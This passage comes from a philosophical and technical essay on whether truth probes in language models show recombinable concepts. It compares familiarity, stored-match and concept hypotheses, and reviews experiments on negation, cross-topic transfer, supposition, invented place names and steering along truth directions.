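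The familiarity hypothesis is that the truth direction tracks how familiar or probable a statement is. Far more sentences on the web place Paris in France than in Japan, and a model trained to predict text needs to learn this difference. It could learn it without representing Paris or France.

The stored-match hypothesis is that the truth direction indicates whether the model has stored two items together. The model might store a list of pairs, such as Paris–France and Tokyo–Japan. Or it might have a separate lookup for each relation, so that it retrieves the country stored for Paris and compares it with the country in the sentence.

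The concept hypothesis is that the truth direction reflects the result of applying one reusable concept to another. The representation of Paris in "Paris is in France" would also contribute to "Paris is old", and the representation of being in France would also contribute to "Lyon is in France". *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) investigates one possible form of this reuse, in which a relation such as "played at" corresponds to a single linear map (one fixed table of weights) that turns the representation of any subject into a prediction of the right object, such as Woodstock for Jimi Hendrix. A model organized this way would need only one representation of Paris, plus a map for each relation.

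Someone with concepts still has to store facts. Ada can't work out that Paris is in France by combining her concepts of Paris and France. She has to learn it. So finding that a model stores facts doesn't count against the concept hypothesis. The test is whether the model can use the parts of a stored fact in other thoughts.

### A grid with 20 true statements

Take 20 cities and the 20 countries they belong to, one city per country. The form "[city] is in [country]" gives 400 statements, of which 20 are true and 380 are false. A classifier that always answers "false" is right 380 times out of 400, which is 95 per cent, although it has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of true statements that the classifier gets right and the share of false ones:

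$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{0}{20} + \tfrac{380}{380}\right) = 50\%$$

Researchers can also balance the sample. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built more than a million statements about 37 relations, such as where someone was born. Each subject appears in one true statement and one false one, and the false answer is always the true answer for some other subject. For example, Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false statement puts him in the Marine Corps. They used relations that almost always have a single right answer, because otherwise a swapped answer might also be true. They also discarded statements in which the subject and the answer shared a word, and sampled subjects at every level of fame.

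Some cues still remained. For statements about people's given names, a classifier that saw only the text of one statement at a time scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple classifiers can reach from the input text alone. The floor was 46 per cent, about chance, for statements that place a city in a country, but 99 per cent for statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". A truth probe that scored 99 per cent would therefore be informative about the model for the city statements but almost uninformative for the number comparisons.

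### Why adding up the parts is not enough

Suppose that the activation for a statement is just the sum of a part that depends on the city, a part that depends on the country, and a part that is the same for every statement. Because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, it splits into the same three parts:

$$s(\text{city}, \text{country}) = f(\text{city}) + g(\text{country}) + c$$

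Now take two cities and their countries. The scores of the two true statements add up to

$$s(\text{Paris}, \text{France}) + s(\text{Tokyo}, \text{Japan}) = f(\text{Paris}) + f(\text{Tokyo}) + g(\text{France}) + g(\text{Japan}) + 2c.$$

The scores of the two false statements, "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France", contain the same terms as the scores of the two true statements, so both pairs have the same total. If the probe classified all four statements correctly, both true statements would score above zero and both false ones would score zero or less, so the true pair would have a higher total. The totals are equal, so no probe of this kind can get all four right. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because that only changes c.

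An additive score can still look quite good. Suppose the model represents the longitude of each city and country, and the probe computes the city's longitude minus the country's, plus 1. In degrees east, Paris and France are both at about 2, Tokyo is at 140 and Japan at 138.

| | in France | in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | 1 | −135 |
| **Tokyo** | 139 | 3 |

The true statements score 1 and 3, and the false ones score −135 and 139, so each pair sums to 4. The probe classifies three of the four statements correctly, but it gives "Tokyo is in France" the highest score.

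The same reasoning limits balanced accuracy on the whole grid. If an additive probe marks all 20 true statements as true, then each of the 190 pairs of cities produces at least one false statement that it also marks as true. It therefore gets at least half of the 380 false statements wrong, and its balanced accuracy is at most 75 per cent. Marking some of the true statements as false doesn't raise the limit. The longitude score would reach this limit if the cities were well spread out from west to east, even for cities that were not in the probe's training data. So on this grid a linear probe has to score above 75 per cent, not just 50, to show that the activation contains more than a sum of separate parts.

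The choice of false statements matters too. Suppose a researcher makes them by pairing each city with the next country to the east, and the easternmost city with the westernmost country. Every city and country then appears in one true and one false statement, but the longitude score still gets 39 of the 40 right. If the researcher instead groups the cities into ten pairs and swaps the countries within each pair, no additive score can get more than 30 of the 40 right. An additive score can get every number comparison right, because whether one number is larger than another depends only on their difference, which is a sum of two parts, one from each number. This probably explains why Garg's classifier did so well on number comparisons from the wording alone.

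*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a tiny transformer with one attention layer. The transformer receives a subject and an attribute, and attention adds together what the weights store about each. The proof also derives the same contradiction from two true pairs and the two pairs made by swapping their attributes.

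They then show that normalization, a standard step that divides an activation by its length, removes the obstacle. The trained transformer adds the attribute it has stored for the subject and subtracts the attribute in the text. When the two match, they partly cancel, so the activation is shorter for a true statement. Suppose a component shared by all statements has size 1, and the activation has length 2 for true statements and 3 for false ones. After division, the shared component is 1/2 for true statements and 1/3 for false ones, so a threshold between these values separates them. The length depends on the subject and the attribute together, so it provides the joint information that a sum of separate parts lacks.

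A linear probe that succeeds on swapped pairs therefore shows that the model has computed something about the pair jointly. But this toy transformer clearly fits the stored-match hypothesis, since it only looks up an attribute and compares. Ravfogel and colleagues trained it on one relation only, and point out that with several relations the same subject would need several lookups. They also looked for the normalization effect in Pythia-6.9B, an ordinary language model, and did not find it. The truth signal in that model built up gradually over many layers.

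### What each hypothesis predicts

Holding statements out of a probe's training data doesn't make them new to the language model, whose own training data may mention Paris thousands of times.

| Test | Familiarity | Stored matches | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Held-out cities and countries** | Probe succeeds if true statements are the more probable ones | Probe succeeds if all matches produce the same signal | Probe succeeds |
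| **Held-out pairs** | Same | Same | Probe succeeds |
| **Held-out relations** | Same | Probe fails if each relation has its own signal | Probe succeeds if the model marks all true propositions alike |
| **Swapped roles** | Reading favours the more common sentence | No stored match to report | Reading depends on who did what |
| **Category mistakes** | Reads as false | Reads as false | No firm prediction |

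Holding out pairs is a stricter test than holding out cities. Each city in the grid has only one true statement, so if the researcher holds out "Paris is in France", Paris and France appear only in false statements during training. A probe that relied on the individual words would therefore classify the held-out statement as false. But all three hypotheses are compatible with success on held-out cities, countries and pairs, so such success doesn't distinguish between them.

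Negated statements help rule out the possibility that a probe tracks familiarity instead of truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the truth of statements with the probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to them. The correlation was 0.85 for statements that place a city in a country, but −0.63 for the negated versions, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe that tracked familiarity should therefore misclassify many negated statements. Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most probable token or the 100th most probable. Researchers can train a probe on these texts and check whether it separates true from false statements as well as a truth probe does.

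A reversal on negated statements doesn't show which of the rival hypotheses is correct, though. A probe might respond to what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, and it would then also give the wrong answer when "not" is added. Garg found the same effect in a classifier that used no model activations. It had memorised pairs of cities and countries from the text, and its accuracy on the negated statements was 35 per cent, well below chance.

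To test swapped roles, a tester can use "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", which contain the same words. Neither is true or false without a context, so the tester writes two short stories, one in which the dog bites and one in which the man does, and follows each story with each sentence. This gives two true combinations and two false ones, and by the argument about Paris and Tokyo, no sum of a story part and a sentence part can separate the true combinations from the false ones. The familiarity hypothesis predicts that the reading will favour the dog as the biter after either story. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover the subject, verb and object from single-vector summaries of sentences, nearly perfectly in most cases. Activations can therefore contain information about who did what, and the test with the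 two stories checks whether the truth reading depends on it.

A related test reverses the relation in the grid. "France is in Paris" is false, but a record that only links Paris with France would mark it as true.

Category mistakes such as "Paris is a prime number" are less useful as tests. Both rival hypotheses predict that these sentences will look like ordinary falsehoods, because nobody writes them as facts and no model has a stored match for them. Philosophers dispute whether such sentences express thoughts at all, so the concept hypothesis makes no firm prediction. Even if a probe did separate them from ordinary falsehoods, this would be weak evidence for concepts, because the probe might be responding only to extreme implausibility. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that the representations in language models reflect human judgments of how plausible events are.

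### Replacing one concept with another

Stored matches and concepts are hard to tell apart by reading activations, however carefully. A stronger test is to change one part of a representation and check whether the truth reading changes accordingly.

Marks and Tegmark ran a similar experiment to find out which activations matter. They gave Llama-2-13B two labelled statements about cities, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked for its label. Then they ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, saved the activations, and inserted them into the Chicago run, one layer and one word position at a time. Three groups of activations moved the answer towards "TRUE". The first was at the city's name, and probably represents the city. The second was at the end of the statement, where they think the model represents whether the whole statement is true. The third was at the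 end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

A test for concepts would have to go further, because at the first layer a word's activation is just its embedding. Replacing Chicago's with Toronto's there is the same as typing a different word, and even Block's list of conversations would respond correctly to that. The tester should instead take the replacement from a later layer and from a different kind of statement. For example, they could take the representation of Tokyo that the model forms while processing "Tokyo is old" and insert it in place of the representation of Paris in statements about location.

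If the concept hypothesis is right, exactly two of the 20 statements of the form "Paris is in [country]" should change. "Paris is in France" should now read as false and "Paris is in Japan" as true. An intervention that merely damaged the processing would be more likely to push all the readings in one direction or scatter them. The same replacement should also change the readings for statements about language, currency and size to fit the facts about Tokyo. If the model had a separate lookup for each relation, we would not expect a state formed while processing a statement about age to supply Tokyo's location.

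This is Davies's test of causal systematicity, applied to a concept instead of a single fact. It has to work for predicates too, so the tester should take the representation of being in France from a statement about Lyon and check whether it can replace the representation of being in Japan in a statement about Paris.

### Checking that the model uses the reading

The truth reading might change correctly with every replacement and still have no effect on what the model writes, so Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use the representation needs a separate test.

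Marks and Tegmark measured use by adding the truth direction to the activations for false statements, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Let d be the probability that the model answers "TRUE" minus the probability that it answers "FALSE", averaged over many statements. If d⁻ is its value for false statements, d⁺ its value for true statements, and d* its value for false statements after the change, the size of the effect is

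$$\frac{d^* - d^-}{d^+ - d^-}$$

If d⁻ is −0.8, d⁺ is 0.8 and the change raises d to 0.4, the effect is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the change did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones.

This measure concerns only the label the model gives a statement. A belief should also affect answers that depend on the statement, as in the umbrella example. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that no comprehensive tests of this kind exist yet, because researchers do not know enough about how such states affect a model's output.

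A model's mistakes provide another check, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with grammar and which might also work for facts. Suppose a model answers that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, and the probe reads that claim as true. The researcher shifts the state that the probe reads towards false and leaves everything else alone. If the model then answers "Ankara", this is evidence that the state caused the wrong answer, and so that it can misrepresent the world.

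### Suppose Paris were in Japan

Evans's constraint is about entertaining thoughts, but most of the tests so far concern only whether a model treats a statement as true. Supposition is closer to what Evans had in mind, because someone who supposes that Paris is in Japan has to work with a thought they reject. A stored list has no entry for Paris and Japan, and the familiarity of the sentence doesn't indicate what follows from it. The grid provides 380 such suppositions, one for each false statement.

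A natural first test is to ask a model, "Suppose Paris were in Japan. What currency would it use?" The model could answer "yen" merely because the prompt mentions Japan and currency, so the test also needs control questions that use almost the same words but have different answers.

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Suppose Paris were in Japan. What currency would it use? | Yen |
| Suppose Paris were in Japan. What currency would Lyon use? | Euro |
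| Suppose a tourist from Japan were in Paris. What currency would the shops there take? | Euro |
| Suppose Paris were in Japan. Would it be the largest city in its country? | No |
| Suppose Paris were in Belgium. Would it be the largest city in its country? | Yes |

The last two questions are the hardest to answer by a shortcut, because their answers depend on both the size of Paris and the sizes of the cities in the other country.

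Supposing that Paris is in Japan is different from being persuaded of it, so the model should still answer afterwards that Paris is in France. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes truth according to the knowledge stored in a model's weights from truth according to information in the prompt. The two conflict during a supposition, which makes the truth reading harder to interpret. If the reading for "Paris is in Japan" switches to true, the model may be representing what holds in the imagined situation, or it may have accepted the premise. If the reading stays false, the model may be representing the imagined situation somewhere else, or not at all. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, cite a finding by Schouten and colleagues that putting a premise before a statement can shift a probe's reading of it. To interpret such a shift,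 a tester also needs to look at the model's answers during and after the supposition.

The premises should conflict with strong associations, because that is where a model without real control over its concepts is most likely to fail. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), Mistral-7B, a small model, was told that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, then asked who lives in Russia. It answered that neither does, because Li Wei is a Chinese name. Models have improved a lot since then, but this is the kind of failure the test has to detect. If the prompt had put Sergey in Russia, the model could have answered correctly from the association alone.

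### Results that would count against each version

The weak version of the constraint requires each concept to appear in some other thoughts. The strongest evidence against it would be a model in which replacing the representation of a city changed the truth reading of one statement and its paraphrases but of no other statement, with the same result for many cities and at every layer. Finding this for only one city would be much weaker evidence. If the model also failed on every supposition that went beyond familiar combinations, its truth representation would resemble a collection of separate detectors, one for each proposition.

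The strong version requires all the meaningful combinations, so persistent gaps would be evidence against it. For example, the representation of a city might carry over between statements about location, language and currency, but never to statements about age. The distribution of failures matters as much as their number. If a model gets 38 suppositions wrong, scattered over the whole grid, noise is the most likely explanation. If the 38 are all the suppositions about two particular countries, and the model still gets them wrong after the tester has reworded and simplified the questions, there is a real gap in what the model can entertain.

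Several other results would count against neither version. One is an ordinary factual error, such as taking Istanbul to be the capital of Turkey. A truth probe trained on statements about location may also fail on statements about age because the model represents truth differently for different subjects. This would violate Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, but not Evans's constraint. Or a probe may fail because the researcher tested the wrong layer. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for simple facts than for arithmetic, so a negative result at one layer is weak evidence.

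A model might also pass the replacement and supposition tests without using its truth direction, while that direction tracks familiarity. The model would then have reusable concepts, but the direction would be a poor candidate for its beliefs.

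## What do truth probes respond to?

Since 2023, researchers have trained many probes to separate true statements from false ones. None of them set out to test the familiarity, stored-match and concept hypotheses, but their results bear on all three. Early probes failed conspicuously on statements containing the word "not".

### Negated sentences

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published one of the first truth probes in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, companies and scientific facts, and tested their probes on a subject left out of the training data. The probes did well, which suggested that language models have a general representation of truth.

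Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model, and also tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on affirmative statements about other subjects classified 81 to 83 per cent of the scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones. They then trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

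About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe with no relevant information would have scored about 50 per cent. These probes scored 37 per cent because they had found something that goes with truth in affirmative statements and tends to go with falsehood in negated ones. This is evidence against the claim that they had found a representation of truth, but it doesn't favour either rival hypothesis, because familiarity and a stored match would both produce this pattern.

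Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that uses no labels. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation always get opposite readings, as truth would require. On Levinstein and Herrmann's data, the method found a direction that only registered whether a sentence contained a negation, and so met this requirement perfectly without tracking truth.

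A model may be able to think that Paris isn't in France, and so satisfy Evans's constraint, even if probes give the wrong truth value for that statement. A thinker can entertain a proposition while being wrong about it. The fault may also lie in the probe, because the model may represent negated statements well in a part of the activation that the probe ignores. If the fault lies in the model, it is a failure of coherence in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, not of recombination. A model would violate the constraint if it used "not" competently on most subjects but couldn't understand "Paris is not in France" however the tester asked. It would then have the concept of negation but be unable to combine it with a thought it could already have.

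### A truth direction that "not" reverses

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation for the failure. They found two directions in the activations of several models that separate true statements from false ones. The separation is the same along the first direction whether or not the statements contain "not", but it reverses along the second when "not" is added. Both directions work for affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those uses a mixture of the two.

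A simplified version of this account shows what happens next. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the part of the activation that depends on truth is

$$x = \tau\, g\, u + \tau\, \pi\, p\, v$$

where u is the general truth direction, v is the direction that depends on polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated), and the two are at right angles and have length 1. The numbers g and p measure how strongly truth shows up along each. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along gu + pv, and its score is

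$$s = \tau\,(g^2 + \pi\, p^2).$$

For affirmative statements the bracket is g² + p², which is always positive, so the probe is right. For negated statements it is g² − p², so its sign depends on which direction is stronger. If g = 1 and p = 2, the bracket is −3 and the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If g = p, the score is 0 for every negated statement, so the probe can't classify them. If g = 2 and p = 1, the bracket is 3 and the probe gets negated statements right, even though it wasn't trained on any.

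All three situations seem to occur in different layers of a single model. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 9 per cent. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly all the negated statements. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about 33 per cent. In the middle layers the general direction became dominant, and the probes began to classify negated statements well. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two directions as a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes that separated true from false in statements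 about cities and in their negations pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then lay at right angles, and finally aligned.

In the early layers, probes seem to read whether Paris and France go together, as both rival hypotheses predict. The later layers are a problem for the simple familiarity hypothesis but are compatible with stored matches. A model could look up whether Paris and France belong together, detect "not" in the sentence and reverse the result. This takes one extra operation on a single yes-or-no signal, and it doesn't require a representation of Paris that the model could use anywhere else. Ben could do the same with his 400 memorised answers.

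### From one topic to another

If a model used a separate lookup with its own signal for each relation, a probe trained on one relation should fail on others. Marks and Tegmark tested this with sets of statements that had little in common. Two sets compared numbers between 51 and 99, one using "larger than", as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the other using "smaller than". A third set gave translations of Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained only on the number comparisons classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish statements correctly.

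This result is impressive because the two topics share almost no vocabulary and a model presumably doesn't use the same lookup for both. It counts against the version of the stored-match hypothesis in which each relation has its own signal. It doesn't rule out familiarity, since the truth of the Spanish statements had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave them. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on a control set of texts that state no facts and have probable or improbable endings. These probes did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on some sets in which true statements tended to be improbable. Familiarity alone therefore cannot explain a probe that succeeds on both the Spanish statements and those sets.

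The size of the model mattered too. In LLaMA-2-7B, statements comparing numbers clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but the direction for "larger than" was the opposite of the one for "smaller than", as expected if the activations mainly reflected which number was bigger. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, perhaps including truth. That seems plausible, although they compared only three models from one family.

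Later experiments with more varied material gave less encouraging results. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was correct, rather than whether a statement in the prompt was true. They tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Probes trained on one general-knowledge set worked well on the others but mostly failed on biology and arithmetic, and probes trained on those subjects failed outside their own subject.

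They also compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and the pairs with higher scores tended to transfer better. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The word better suits the results in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), where similarities between the directions for correct answers on three sets of questions in five models were mostly below 0.17 and never above 0.31.

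Other papers are more optimistic about a general truth direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, concluded that a single boundary between truthful and untruthful outputs may exist across tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. On this view, a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that there is no general direction, because the probe may have learned cues specific to its training data even if a more general cue was available. As evidence, the paper reports that probes trained on all the domains together do find a direction that works for all of them.

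That evidence is weaker than it looks. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did nearly as well as seven specialised probes, but so did a probe made by adding up the seven specialised directions. Suppose correctness in arithmetic shows up only along one direction and correctness in biology only along another, at right angles to it. The sum of the two directions classifies both kinds of answer correctly, since each direction contributes nothing on the other's subject. A single probe that works on every task may therefore be a sum of unrelated detectors. A better test is to leave a subject out of training. When Azizian and colleagues did this, accuracy dropped substantially on every task.

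The transfer of probes among general-knowledge tasks fits the stored-match hypothesis well if successful lookups of any kind leave a common trace. Arithmetic answers aren't looked up in the same way, so there is no reason to expect them to leave the same trace. But the failures to transfer to arithmetic aren't evidence against the concept hypothesis as such, because it allows a model to mark truth differently in arithmetic and geography.

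### Why training would produce a truth signal

It is not obvious why a model that only predicts text would separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that it does so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text has just asserted that the moon landing was a hoax, a good predictor should raise the probability that it will also assert that the earth is flat.

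They calculated how much this could help. Suppose that a proportion ρ of texts contain only correct answers, and the rest contain answers picked at random from a very large set. A model that has memorised the correct answers, and works out from the first answer which kind of text it is reading, can predict the second answer better. The saving, measured in bits (one bit is the information in a fair coin toss), is

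$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

If half the texts are reliable, the saving is 1 bit, but if 99 per cent are reliable, it is only about 0.08 bits. Even so, when Ravfogel and colleagues trained tiny transformers on artificial data of the second kind, a linear separation between true and false appeared. The networks memorised the individual answers in a few steps but took much longer to learn to separate true from false.

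The evidence that real text behaves this way is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" 0.09 per cent of the time, about twice the 0.044 per cent expected by chance. But that label means that an event didn't happen, and an article can truthfully report that a merger fell through.

This is the most detailed account so far of where a truth direction might come from. Like the mechanism inside these networks, it supports the view that the direction tracks stored matches between subjects and answers. In the artificial data, the "true" answer is the one the training text usually gives for that subject, so a network that learned from such data would also mark a popular misconception as true.

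### Statements that no lookup can settle

Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A model would have to recall several facts and count to find out that this is true. Probes were almost perfect by the middle layers for single facts and for two facts joined by "and". For the counting statements, the truth signal appeared much later and never settled into a stable direction. Arithmetic with several operations showed a similar pattern. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall facts.

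This is weaker evidence for stored matches than it first seems. The models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and they had to arrive at the truth value in a single reading, without working through the steps. A person who read the sentence about German cities once, at normal speed, might not know whether it was true either, and that wouldn't show that they lacked the concept of Germany. The directions also changed when "Is the following correct?" came before the statement, and probes trained without the question did poorly with it. So the probes may be responsible for at least part of the failure.

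Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) used sentences that depend on an earlier sentence in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. In one set of prompts, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" describes a picture, and the probe reads the hypothesis "The children are wet". The model can't see the picture, so it has no stored fact about these children. On a second set, which used school science questions, one probe for Llama-2-7B assigned correct answers an average probability of 0.50 with no premises and 0.92 after premises that supported them. It assigned incorrect answers 0.10 after the same premises.

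Fixed stored matches can't explain this, because the reading of the same sentence changes with its context. A more flexible version of the familiarity hypothesis could, since "wet" becomes a more probable word once a text has mentioned children in water. The errors give this version some support. An unrelated premise should make no difference, but on average it moved the same probe's reading more than half as far as the relevant one did. For most probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise had about as much effect as a relevant one, whereas a thinker who understood both sentences would presumably be better at ignoring it.

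Schouten and colleagues found that instruction-tuned OLMo-7B was more sensitive than the original model to whether a premise was affirmed or denied. They take this to mean that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment. If so, probe readings during a supposition will be even harder to interpret. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma found in *How Context Shapes Truth* that adding context generally widens the gap between true and false statements in the activations of four models. The truth directions with and without context are roughly at right angles in the early layers and converge in the middle ones. A probe fitted to statements without context would therefore probably give meaningless readings on suppositions in an early layer.

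### Cities that do not exist

Most truth probes can only classify a sentence as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested such probes on sentences that are neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Both names are invented, so no model can have learned anything about them. The tests covered 16 open models and used statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

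As with category mistakes, the familiarity and stored-match hypotheses both predict that such statements will look false. But probes of the usual kind often confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or as false, even with a method that allowed them to abstain. They also gave confident readings in the middle of a sentence, at words such as "the", "city" and "of". At those points there isn't yet a proposition, so the probes must have been responding to something other than a proposition's truth.

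Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither, using every word of a statement instead of only the last. It was more accurate than the two-way probes and carried over better to other subjects. The directions it found for true and false were not opposites, as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line.

The signal for "neither" might only reflect that the names are unfamiliar, which would be sensible for a model to represent but has little to do with truth. By Evans's standard, seeing the name "Staakess" isn't enough to have a concept of the place, so the generality constraint doesn't require the model to be able to entertain thoughts about it. These results are therefore useful evidence about probes but tell us very little about recombination.

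### Pushing activations along the truth direction

To test whether a model uses its truth direction, researchers push its activations along that direction and see what the model does. Marks and Tegmark did this while the model labeled statements about Spanish words "TRUE" or "FALSE". They computed the directions from other data by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The table gives the size of the effect in each direction, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete reversal.

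| Data used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cities** | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| **Cities and their negations** | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| **"Larger than" and "smaller than"** | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| **Probable and improbable text** | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities changed the labels of statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the model uses something that the two topics share. But in the last row, a probability direction, learned from texts that state no facts, was nearly as good at making false statements pass as true. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because truth and probability are so closely correlated in the Spanish statements. The probability direction was much worse at making true statements pass as false, especially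 in the larger model, so probability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A test on negated statements, where truth and probability diverge, would have separated the two hypotheses better.

A direction's accuracy in classifying statements was a poor guide to whether the model used it. In the 13B model, directions found by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe, classified the Spanish statements about as well as the directions in the table. Yet the logistic regression direction learned from cities had an effect of only 0.13 on false statements, compared with 0.77 for the cities direction in the table.

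Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a stricter control. They cut a sentence off before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", pushed the activation towards or away from truth, and compared the change in the probability of "Latvia" with the change for random words of the same length. The extra effect on the correct answer was modest, at about 0.44 standard deviations for their own probe's direction and 0.16 for a direction of the kind in the table.

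If a truth reading reflects a belief, we would expect it to affect how the model judges other statements. Neither experiment shows this, but there is some evidence for it elsewhere. Schouten and colleagues changed Llama-2-13B's activations at a premise so that the premise read as less true. Hypotheses that followed from the premise then became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that contradicted it became more probable. Yang (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found that a model takes back an answer only when its internal state represents the answer as incorrect, and that changing this state in either direction changes whether the model takes the answer back. The model was also more likely to check an answer that its internal state represented as incorrect. Yang also reports that these states often disagree with what the model appears to know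 when asked simple factual questions, so it isn't obvious which of the two should count as the model's belief.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards together. They trained linear probes on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, the units that move information between words. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately on coherence. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. When the training data were diverse, the truth directions were consistent across subjects, which met the uniformity standard. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

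That conclusion is reasonable on such accounts, and makes it harder to dismiss truth directions as artefacts of the probes. But a thinker like Ben could meet all four standards with memorised answers, so meeting them doesn't show whether a thinker has reusable concepts.

### Familiar concepts in new combinations

Almost all of these experiments change a whole statement by adding "not", joining it to another statement with "and", moving to a new topic, or putting a premise in front. The parts inside the statement have been studied much less. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose simple statements so that truth would not depend on "context or compositional structure". That suited their aim of finding out whether a probe responds to truth at all, but their data can't show whether the truth reading depends on recombinable parts.

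Marks and Tegmark's cities data are a good example of careful work that still leaves gaps. They used large cities whose names belong to only one place, and each city appears in one true statement and one false one. They chose the false country at random, in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that ending in "China" would not be an easy cue that a statement is true. But in a grid of 20 cities and 20 countries, this method would use at most 40 of the 400 statements. It also would not ensure that the false statements swap the countries of two cities, which is the condition under which adding separate scores for the city and the country must fail to separate true from false. And every city appears with the same predicate, "is in", so the data can't show whether the model represents Paris here the same way it would when thinking about the age of Paris.

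Testing a truth probe on a new topic doesn't isolate recombination. If a probe trained on cities fails on companies, the cause could be the new names, the new relation or a separate truth signal for companies. A test of recombination would keep every concept familiar and change only the pairing. For instance, a researcher could train a probe on statements about the locations of one group of cities and the ages of another, then test it on statements about the ages of the first group. Even then, the language model may have already seen the pairings that are new to the probe.

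Steering along a truth direction doesn't show whether concepts can be recombined either, because it changes whether the model treats a whole statement as true, however the model built that statement. Among these studies, Marks and Tegmark's replacement of Chicago with Toronto comes closest to carrying a single concept from one kind of statement to another, but both names came from the same sentence about location.

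Better truth probes won't show whether a model has recombinable concepts. A perfect probe would give the same reading for "Paris is in France", "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", because all three are true. The more purely a direction tracks truth, the less it can reveal about a statement's subject matter. Evidence for concepts has to come from the rest of the activation, where the model must somehow record that Paris, not Tokyo, is in France.

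## How do language models bind concepts into propositions?

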